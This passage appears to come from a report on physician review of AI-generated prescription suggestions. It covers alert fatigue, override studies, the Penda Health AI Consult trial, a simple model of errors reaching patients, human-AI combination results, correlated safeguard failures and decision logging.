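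The kidney warnings show why the reviewers had to read charts. Clinicians were nearly always wrong to override them for inpatients but mostly right in intensive care, because about half of the warnings overridden there concerned electrolytes such as potassium and had little clinical importance. In contrast to the overall figures, intensive care clinicians overrode only 2.3% of warnings based on the patient's age, and 18 of the 21 overrides that the pharmacists examined were inappropriate.

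Some warnings were wrong in ways that more attentive physicians would not have fixed. The intensive care software warned about two anticoagulants when the clinician was replacing one with the other. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medicines that appeared when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

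The intensive care researchers also found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. In one case, a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm measurement received trazodone despite a warning about combining it with ritonavir, went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers could not be sure whether the override contributed. They were certain that the drug caused the harm in only 4 of 56 events, and many of the rest were electrocardiogram changes that other studies might not have counted as harm. The sixfold difference is good evidence that the overrides pharmacists judged inappropriate were riskier, but it is an unreliable estimate of how much harm those overrides cause.

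Chart review may miss something a clinician knew but never wrote down. It is also slow, so most hospitals use the override rate instead. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a recent review, advises managers to also track response times, reasons for overrides and later safety problems.

### Overload and learned disregard

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort into useful and useless. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians learn to disregard warnings they have seen many times. If the cause is overload, developers need to cut useless warnings, but if it is desensitization, redesigning the warnings might be enough.

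Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The strongest results concerned reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept about 14% if she received one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

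These results support the overload explanation, but the study was observational and could not prove that extra reminders lowered acceptance. The pattern was weaker for drug warnings, perhaps because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had little room to fall.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Of the six new reminders they followed, only a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed acceptance peaking early and then falling. Many of those patients had probably received the vaccine elsewhere by late season. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and none was a drug warning. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

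Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. This could be a bad habit, but it could also be sensible if the warning was about two drugs the patient had taken together for months without trouble.

In this study, Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not how they thought about them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another recent review, therefore overstates the study when it credits them with a model in which heavy alerting moves clinicians from analytical to automatic thinking, though that shift may well happen.

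Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued is also an unreliable test. A hospital clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don’t rely on those alerts, so there’s no fatigue involved." A physician who has stopped reading a review screen may also feel no fatigue.

### How many reviews matter

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are real problems. At a review gate, this is the share of stopped suggestions that are wrong. If 14 of 250 stopped suggestions are wrong, the positive predictive value is 5.6%, and physicians would do about 18 reviews for each wrong suggestion.

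The count of 14 has to come from an independent check of all 250 suggestions, or of a random sample. Counting the physicians' rejections instead would leave out the errors they missed and include good suggestions they turned down.

Real warning systems can have similarly low values. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that reviewers judged only 28 of 382 drug warnings (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs because clinicians often overrode their warnings, so the figure for all warnings was probably higher. The anticoagulant system that Jeong and colleagues tested had a higher value, 23%.

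A higher positive predictive value does not always make patients safer. Suppose a builder removes a trigger that accounts for 100 of the 250 reviews and only one of the 14 errors. That value rises to 13 ÷ 150, or 8.7%, and physicians have 40% fewer reviews to do, but one wrong suggestion now goes unreviewed. If physicians previously caught half of the 14 errors, they must now catch at least 7 of the remaining 13, or about 54%, to do as well as before. Such a small improvement seems plausible with fewer reviews, though the builder would have to measure it. The calculation also counts all errors equally, and no builder should accept missing a lithium overdose to catch a few more duplicate antihistamines.

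### Ways to reduce the burden

Ranking warnings by severity lets clinicians concentrate on the dangerous ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians complied with 29% of warnings at the center that displayed them differently according to severity, and with 10% at the center that did not.

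Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe warnings at the first center, which used ranking, and 34% at the second, which did not. This difference is weaker evidence for ranking because the first center's most severe warnings were hard stops, which can delay necessary treatment, as they did in the Strom trial. The moderately severe warnings provide a fairer comparison. Clinicians complied with 29% of those at the first center and 10% at the second, though other differences between the centers may still explain part of the gap.

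Adding a severity label to the text of warnings is not enough to keep physicians from dismissing them. When van der Sijs tried this at her hospital, physicians were better informed but overrode more warnings. Busy physicians may treat the labels as permission to skip everything below the top level, which is fine only if the levels are right.

Hospitals can also switch off poor warnings, but clinicians may disagree about which ones are poor, and a surgeon may need a warning that a kidney specialist does not. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked physicians and hospital pharmacists about 24 interaction warnings that clinicians often overrode. Switching them off across the hospital proved problematic because physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs, and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients.

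Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee relied on volunteers to prune its alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, Clickbusters, which ran for two rounds of about three months each. At the start, the center's 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week. Each volunteer chose an alert and followed ten steps, which included checking how often users accepted it, contacting the people who saw it most, reviewing the medical evidence and testing any change.

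The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42 and switched off 10, which cut the weekly alert total by more than 70,000, or about 15%. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of that reduction. The other changes reduced the total much less, though some corrected errors or made alerts clearer. The published results do not show whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

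Efforts to reduce unnecessary reviews should start with the trigger that produces the most reviews per real error. Some repeat reviews could also be cut. If a physician approved a drug last month and neither the dose nor the patient's condition has changed, a second review may add little unless a required blood test is overdue.

Machine-learning filters are meant to do this pruning automatically by learning which warnings each prescriber tends to override and hiding similar ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that such filters have worked in studies at single sites, which is too little evidence for routine use. Learning from overrides is also dangerous. The inpatient clinicians in Nanji's study were wrong nearly every time they overrode a kidney warning, so a filter that copied them would hide some of the hospital's most valuable warnings. A safer filter would learn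 from expert chart reviews, but those are expensive.

### A language model as a safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, used a language model to decide when a warning was worth interrupting a clinician. The system, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested it during ordinary visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

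Whenever a clinician finished a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model checked everything entered so far. If it found no problem, it showed a green check mark. For a moderate concern, it showed a yellow bell that the clinician could open or ignore. For a serious concern, it showed a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could leave her decision unchanged.

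Clinicians had to request advice from Penda's first version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. When Penda tested the new version, it produced too many red signals about missing details in patients' histories, so the team loosened the threshold. If advice came only as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to reverse.

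From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The clinicians were clinical officers rather than physicians, with three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. For the other half, the model ran but displayed nothing, so the researchers could see which signals those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the study concerned an AI tool, then rated the records of 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits.

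In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left at least one red signal unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who could not see the signals, so the pop-ups were having very little effect. Penda's managers checked the red signals, found most of them sound, and concluded that they had to persuade clinicians to use them.

Clinicians were coached by respected colleagues at their own clinics and shown real cases in which a red signal had improved care. Each clinician also learned her own rate of unresolved red signals and how it compared with her colleagues' rates. Some had been writing their notes after the patient left, too late for any warning to help, so the coaches taught them to write during the visit. Unresolved red signals fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it.

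The reduction in errors, compared with clinicians who had no AI Consult, also grew for everything except the choice of tests:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance. Coaching probably explains much of the later improvement, but Penda had also refined the signals and cut the model's average response time to under three seconds, and the study cannot separate these effects. Support also didn't reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most red signals unresolved slipped back toward the end of the study.

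A reduction of 12.7% means about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. That is a large benefit if the ratings are sound, but two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The physician panel found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment signal was red, but also in 33.6% of those where it was green. A clinician who took a green signal as proof that the prescription was right would often have been wrong.

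Penda's clinicians made their own decisions and the model flagged some of them, so the error reductions do not predict how well a physician would catch the model's mistakes. Penda's method of monitoring its clinicians transfers more easily to a review gate. A clinic could track how often each physician approves a suggestion unchanged despite a red doubt warning, then discuss a few of those cases with her.

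### Setting a daily review limit

No good evidence supports a specific daily limit on reviews per physician. Van der Sijs mentions a proposal that clinicians override no more than 40% of warnings, but those who proposed it gave no reason for the figure, and it limits overrides rather than workload. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses judged their own vigilance, though, and handling an alert takes far less work than reviewing a prescription. Ancker's results suggest that extra reminders reduce acceptance but do not identify a safe maximum.

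A clinic therefore has to find its own limit. The numbers in this procedure are examples:

1. Ask several physicians to review 30 past suggestions each, with the full record open and no time pressure. Time new drugs, dose increases and renewals separately. For each type, use a time long enough for three-quarters of the reviews.
2. Divide the time set aside for reviewing by the time per review. A physician with 60 minutes and four minutes per review can do 15. Keep a fifth of the hour free for phone calls and missing test results, which lowers the starting limit to 12.
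3. Place test cases near the beginning and end of the physicians' queues. A test case is a suggestion that the clinic knows to be wrong and keeps from reaching any patient.
4. Compare the detection rates. If physicians catch clearly fewer errors near the end, lower the limit and test again. If the rate holds up and is acceptable, raise the limit by two or three reviews and repeat the test.
5. Repeat the procedure whenever the software, the triggers or the mix of patients changes substantially.

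For Step 4, a clinic needs roughly 80 test cases at each end of the queue to have about an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%. Ten physicians who each receive one test case every two days would need 32 working days to complete all 160 cases. A small practice might have to pool its results with others or accept a cautious limit. Test cases make errors more common than usual, so the true detection rates could be lower than measured at both ends.

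The daily review limit for each physician must not rise just because the queue is long. If the triggers stop 60 suggestions a day and each physician can review 12, the clinic needs five reviewers. With four, 12 suggestions will go unreviewed every day. The clinic then has to find another reviewer, remove triggers that rarely catch errors, or reduce the number of suggestions the software makes.

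## How much harm a review gate can prevent

Whether a clinic should add a reviewer or drop a trigger depends on how many wrong suggestions would reach patients under each option. A short formula gives a rough estimate of that number.

### A simple formula

Let W be the number of wrong suggestions that the software makes in a day. The triggers send a share of them, s, to the review gate, so physicians see s × W. With a detection rate of d, they stop W × s × d, and the rest get through:

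Wrong suggestions reaching patients = W × (1 − s × d)

The share of errors the gate stops is the share its triggers select (s) multiplied by the share of those that physicians catch (d), so it is lower than either figure alone. If the triggers select 70% of errors and physicians catch 60% of those, the gate stops only 42%. Adding a percentage point to the lower of the two figures stops more errors than adding it to the higher one.

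Review also has drawbacks. If physicians review R suggestions, R − s × W of them are correct, and physicians will reject a share f of those correct suggestions. The affected patients lose a suitable drug or wait longer for it. Review also takes physician time, equal to R multiplied by the minutes per review.

### An invented clinic

Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions a day, of which 20 are wrong. The clinic can use narrow triggers or wide ones. All the figures are invented, including a 5% rejection rate for correct suggestions:

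| | Narrow triggers | Wide triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions reviewed | 250 | 500 |
| Wrong suggestions among them | 14 | 17 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 45% |
| Wrong suggestions stopped | 8.4 | 7.65 |
| **Wrong suggestions reaching patients** | **11.6** | **12.35** |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 12 | 24 |
| Physician time at two minutes each | 8.3 hours | 16.7 hours |

The wide triggers find three more errors, but they double the review work and leave patients slightly worse off. Two minutes is a plausible time for a simple check. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that pharmacists in a Shanghai hospital averaged 2.33 minutes per prescription. Checking a first-time anticoagulant prescription would take longer.

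The result depends on the assumption that detection falls from 60% to 45% when the queue doubles. If detection stayed above about 49% (8.4 ÷ 17), the wide triggers would stop more errors. Some fall is likely, since heavy workloads and rare errors both seem to make people less watchful, but nobody has measured how large it is for prescribing.

The detection rate might not fall if the clinic doubled the number of reviewers, although each would still see fewer errors per hundred suggestions. It also might not fall if the three extra errors were gross overdoses, which physicians notice easily. Sorting the queue could help too. If physicians reviewed the original 250 suggestions first and still caught 8.4 errors there, catching one of the three extra errors would reduce the number reaching patients to 10.6.

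### From errors to harm

The formula gives a duplicate antihistamine and a lithium overdose the same weight. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* reports that 27.2% of 5,384 clinical prescribing errors in children's hospital care could have caused harm serious enough to need treatment, or worse. If the same share applied to the invented clinic, the narrow triggers would prevent about 2.3 such errors a day, and preventing each one would take more than three and a half hours of physician time. Software may make a different mix of errors, so a clinic should rate the severity of the errors its own software makes.

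Fewer errors may not produce a measurable improvement in patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where some clinicians had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had this help and 2.0% of other patients, and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. Like AI Consult, the model only advised clinicians, and two weeks is too short to reveal slow harms such as kidney damage.

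W also leaves out everything the software should have suggested but didn't. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on 100 cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The scoring sometimes counted a step as missing when the advice only implied it. Even so, a gate that checks proposed prescriptions will not catch the omission of a drug or blood test that nobody proposed.

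### When review makes decisions worse

With the narrow triggers, physicians stop 8.4 wrong suggestions and reject about 12 correct ones. If following a wrong suggestion and rejecting a correct one were equally harmful, the gate would do more harm than good. To avoid that, physicians could reject no more than 3.6% of correct suggestions (8.4 ÷ 236).

Letting a wrong suggestion through is usually more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because a physician who rejects a correct suggestion can prescribe something else that works. At the rates in Festor's intensive care simulation, where physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses but also 29% of safe ones, the hypothetical gate would stop about 12 wrong suggestions and 68 correct ones. Letting a wrong suggestion through would then have to be about six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one for the gate to prevent more harm than it causes.

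*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments outside prescribing that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to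 trust the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and found a similar loss of 0.35 compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. That figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other features of those experiments.

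Trials with clinicians mostly fit the pattern, with one useful exception:

| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney diagnoses (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| General diagnoses (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Checking prescriptions (Liu, Ding and colleagues) | 82.6% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants on difficult written cases, some with suggestions from GPT-5. Only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Participants lost more by not taking good advice, correcting only 85 of 178 wrong answers when GPT-5 had the right one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the difference between clinicians working with the AI and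 the AI alone could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues saw the same reluctance among 101 US physicians who planned patients' care. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. The physicians would have outscored GPT-5.4 if they had added everything useful from its responses. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports that in all six clinical settings, covering 8,723 judgments, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. For melanoma, at least, the gap was small.

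The Shanghai pharmacists are the exception, and their task was the closest to prescribing. Two junior pharmacists checked 213 prescriptions, 62 of which experts had judged inappropriate. On their own, the pharmacists caught 34 of the 62. The AI caught all 62 but also flagged 15 appropriate prescriptions. With its help, the pharmacists caught 61 and wrongly flagged 5. The AI found the errors and the pharmacists removed false alarms, which is a sensible division of labor. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, also found that a language model and a clinician together detected more medication errors than either alone.

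*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a setup much closer to a review gate. An AI interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. Experienced primary care physicians could edit both drafts and had to approve the message before it was sent. Their edits improved the diagnoses in about 4 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The edits affected treatment plans less. Review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

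These results don't show that a clinic should remove its gate. They compare average scores, and a physician who slightly lowers the average may still prevent a rare death. They also cover all the cases in each set, while physicians at a gate review only selected suggestions. Software that beats physicians on most suggestions may do worse than they do on first-time drugs for patients with incomplete records. If Vaccaro's pattern holds for prescribing, the best triggers would select the suggestions that physicians judge better than the software does. A clinic can identify those suggestions only by testing physicians and the software on the same cases.

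### What test cases leave out

A written case gives the physician and the AI the same tidy facts, but in practice a physician can also examine the patient, hear hesitation in an answer and ask another question. This is a serious objection to using written cases to compare physicians with AI alone, and studies of real patients support it.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE interviewed patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. In earlier simulations, AMIE had beaten physicians who could communicate only by text. With 98 real patients, raters who did not know the source of each plan saw no significant difference in diagnosis, appropriateness or safety, and found the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The physicians could examine the patient and read the medical record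 and AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the interview. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic.

In real visits, though, raters do not always prefer the physician's recommendations to the AI's. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 video visits to a virtual clinic. Raters preferred the AI's recommendations in 20.8% of visits and the physician's in 11.3%, and scored the two equally in the rest. The AI's developer paid for the study, the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the comparison left out visits in which the AI gave no recommendation because its confidence was low. The physicians' advantages included hearing some patients give a different account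 on video than in the earlier chat, and seeing signs in others that contradicted the AI's diagnosis.

A physician at a review gate often sees only a screen, with data from the same record that the software used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues mathematically that the more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the less the person can add. She may also treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both are relying on the same facts. Under the framework, when the overlap is high enough, combining their judgments is never the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. This result is theoretical, not clinical, but it is a good reason to let the reviewer call the patient.

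### Other safeguards

A clinic can also spend its effort on safeguards other than physician review. They catch different errors, as this table of rough judgments shows:

| Error | Fixed dose limit | Restricted drug list | Pharmacist | Second AI model | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the usual dose | Yes | Only if the drug is excluded | Usually | Usually | Often too late |
| Usual lithium dose, poor kidney test on record | No | If lithium is excluded | Often | Often | Yes, with a blood test |
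| Usual lithium dose, kidney test missing | No | If lithium is excluded | If she asks for a test | If told to stop when data are missing | Yes, with a blood test |
| Wrong diagnosis on record | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, if the patient does not improve |
| Needed drug never suggested | No | No | If she reviews all treatment | If asked to look | Sometimes |

Fixed dose limits are the best protection against gross overdoses because they aren't subject to fatigue, but they cover only a small part of the problem. Of the 67 errors in the Shanghai prescriptions, 51 concerned the reason for prescribing the drug and only 11 concerned the dose.

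**A restricted drug list** reduces the possible harm before any review. Nolla's short acne list, for example, rules out a lithium overdose. But the restriction disadvantages patients who need a drug that is not on the list, and a wrong choice from the list is still possible.

Pharmacists can catch errors that software misses, but their results vary widely. At a Chinese center that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that they found problems, including wrong drugs and doses, in 0.24% of prescriptions under the usual arrangement and 1% under a new pharmacist-led one. Neither figure shows how many errors they missed. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports that pharmacists in Saudi Arabia independently recalculated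 doses when checking children's prescriptions. Recalculating a dose is safer than asking whether the displayed one looks right.

Pharmacists who review a patient's whole treatment can also find missing drugs. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* reports that errors in a surgical intensive care unit fell from 14.12% of monitored medicines to 5.13%, then 3.25%, in the phases with clinical pharmacists. The most common error beforehand was failing to prescribe a drug the patient needed, and those cases fell from 361 to 82. A pharmacist who sees only the order under review could not have found most of these omissions. Other changes on the unit may have contributed to both declines.

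A second AI model costs little to run and can check every suggestion, including those that no trigger selects. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model made the final decision. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among those from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that when two models both erred on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two good models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

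**Follow-up** happens after the first dose, so it cannot prevent a severe allergic reaction to that dose. It can shorten harm that develops more slowly, and it is the only safeguard here that can detect problems that begin after the prescription. For lithium, a blood test about a week after a dose increase would show whether the level had risen too far, even if whoever approved the increase had misjudged the patient's kidney function.

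### When layers fail together

As with two independent reviewers, layers reduce risk quickly when their misses are unrelated. If three such layers each catch 60% of errors, 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all of them. Of the invented clinic's 20 wrong suggestions, about one would reach a patient.

Now suppose that 30% of the errors come from a fact missing from the record, and every layer relies on that record. No layer catches those errors, but each catches about 86% of the rest, so its overall detection rate is still 60%. About 30% of all errors now get past all three layers, and six wrong suggestions reach patients instead of one. Measuring each layer separately would not reveal this increase.

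Suppose a lithium patient had a kidney test at another hospital last week that showed reduced function, but the result isn't in the record the software uses. The software proposes a dose based on an older, normal result. The review trigger, the physician and a second model all rely on that same result, so an overdose can pass review even if every step works as designed.

The Shanghai study has the same limitation. Its data included each patient's age, sex and diagnosis, along with the drug, dose, route and frequency, but no kidney tests. The pharmacists, the AI and the experts who decided which prescriptions were wrong could all have missed a normal dose that was dangerous because of kidney disease. The 98% detection rate applies only to errors that were visible in the recorded data.

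Safety checks can share a faulty reference as well as missing data. If the software, the dose limits and the pharmacist all rely on one drug database, an outdated maximum dose in it will cause the same error in all three.

A new layer of review is most useful when it adds information the other layers lack. A pharmacist with dispensing records from other clinics may find a drug that was missing from the software's data. A nurse who asks about recent hospital stays may learn of a kidney test missing from the record. A clinic can look for gaps the layers share by deleting one important fact from a set of test cases and counting how many layers still stop each suggestion.

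## Logging decisions and reading the rejection patterns

A review gate can record every suggestion and what the physician did with it. If the entries are detailed enough, a clinic can use them to find faulty rules, outdated data and unusual reviewing habits. However, the clinic cannot tell from the log which of the approved suggestions were wrong.

### What to record

Health record systems already log who opened a chart and when, but usually not what an AI model proposed or which data it used. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording this information. Each run of a model creates an entry with fields for the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the output, any feedback and what happened afterward. The system opens the entry before the model responds, so it also records failed runs, and it can add the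 patient's outcome weeks later.

A review gate needs a detailed record of the physician's decision. In the trial protocol *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults*, for example, physicians record whether they adopted each AI recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give a reason if they did not adopt it fully.

In the invented entry below, the software proposes gabapentin for a 76-year-old woman with nerve pain after shingles. Her kidneys, which clear the drug from the body, have weakened, so the physician lowers the dose.

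| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Entry | No. 0382, opened October 14, 2026, at 10:42:10 |
| Patient | Internal number, linked to the health record |
| Suggestion as shown | Gabapentin 300 mg, three times a day, 42 capsules, for nerve pain after shingles |
| Versions | Prescribing model 3.1, review rules 4.2, drug database of October 1 |
| Data the model used | Age 76, weight 58 kg, creatinine 0.7 from August 2025 |
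| Trigger | First-time drug: no gabapentin dispensed in the past 365 days |
| Data displayed | Age, weight, allergies, current medicines, creatinine 1.2 from October 5, 2026, estimated kidney clearance 37 mL a minute |
| Time on screen | 2 minutes 48 seconds, 35 of them without activity |
| Action | Changed and approved |
| Exact change | Times per day from 3 to 2, quantity from 42 to 28, daily dose from 900 to 600 mg |
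| Reason | "Wrong dose," with the comment "kidneys worse than last year" |
| Reviewer | Internal number, family medicine, ninth review of the day |
| Signed prescription | Gabapentin 300 mg, twice a day, 28 capsules |
| Later events | Dispensed October 14. Nurse's call on October 28: less pain, no dizziness or falls. No hospital visit within 30 days |

The entry lists the data the model used separately from the data shown on the screen because the two can differ. Here the model used a 14-month-old kidney test, although the record held a newer one. If the log kept only the values on the screen, a developer might conclude that the model had miscalculated the dose, when in fact the software had retrieved the wrong test.

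Later events can change how a decision looks. Noori and colleagues describe a Vietnamese hospital that used MedLog with software that warns when tetanus patients are getting worse. For one patient, clinicians dismissed five alerts or marked them uncertain, and the patient's condition became severe within six hours of each. But an uneventful month does not prove that a dose was right, because many wrong doses cause no visible harm.

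The log contains sensitive information about patients and physicians, so only people who need it should have access. MedLog can store links to clinical data instead of copies, which limits what a leak would expose, but the links must lead to the values at the time of the decision. Large systems may have to keep only a sample of their detailed entries. A clinic that reviews 250 suggestions a day creates roughly 60,000 entries a year and can keep them all, as the law may require.

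### Keeping the original suggestion

If the log omitted the original suggestion, the gabapentin entry would look like simple agreement, because the software proposed gabapentin and the physician prescribed it. The agreement rate counts modifications as approvals, so a model that got every dose wrong could still score 100% if physicians corrected each one. A clinic should therefore report unchanged approvals, modifications and rejections separately.

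Studies of AI-drafted visit notes show how much comparing a draft with the final version can reveal. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes at a California health system. Software marked every word that the 73 clinicians had inserted, deleted or replaced, for a total of 1,804 changes. Of the 713 edited passages, 27.3% involved medication, and these edits most often added or corrected details such as the dose, frequency or route. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" in the draft to 500 mg.

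A change does not prove that the original was wrong. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians also edit for legal and workflow reasons. A physician might likewise reduce a quantity from 90 tablets to 30 because the patient's insurer covers only a month's supply at a time.

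An unchanged suggestion isn't necessarily right either. In Biro's simulation of drafted replies to patients, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates.

### Why time on screen is weak evidence

A very short time on screen can show that a physician did not read the data, because nobody can check a new patient's kidney function, weight and other medicines in three seconds. But she may have seen the patient ten minutes earlier and already known the results.

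A long time on screen is much weaker evidence of how carefully a physician reviewed a suggestion than a short time is, because she may have answered the phone with the screen open. Recording inactive time and the results she opened helps a little, but she can open a result without using it. If managers rank physicians by time on screen, some will leave the screen open longer. The measure is best used to choose which approvals a colleague should check.

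### Rejections that cluster on one drug

If physicians reject a large share of the suggestions for one drug, the cause may be a faulty rule or outdated data. The clinic should compare rejection rates rather than totals, because a drug that the software suggests often will have many rejections even if its suggestions are good.

Physicians' complaints can reveal such faults. At Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, clinicians who overrode an alert could type a comment, and a student researcher noticed that some of the comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then investigated all 120 alert rules that had at least 10 comments, comparing up to 50 comments per rule with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared when it should not have under the rule's own logic. Another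 13 worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart.

One rule warned about patients on digoxin, a heart drug, if their potassium was low or nobody had measured it in the past 90 days. One clinician complained that a patient's potassium was 4.3, which is normal. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed," which laboratories write when a blood sample is damaged. After the hospital group corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a different class. A third called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, even those who used it only as eye drops.

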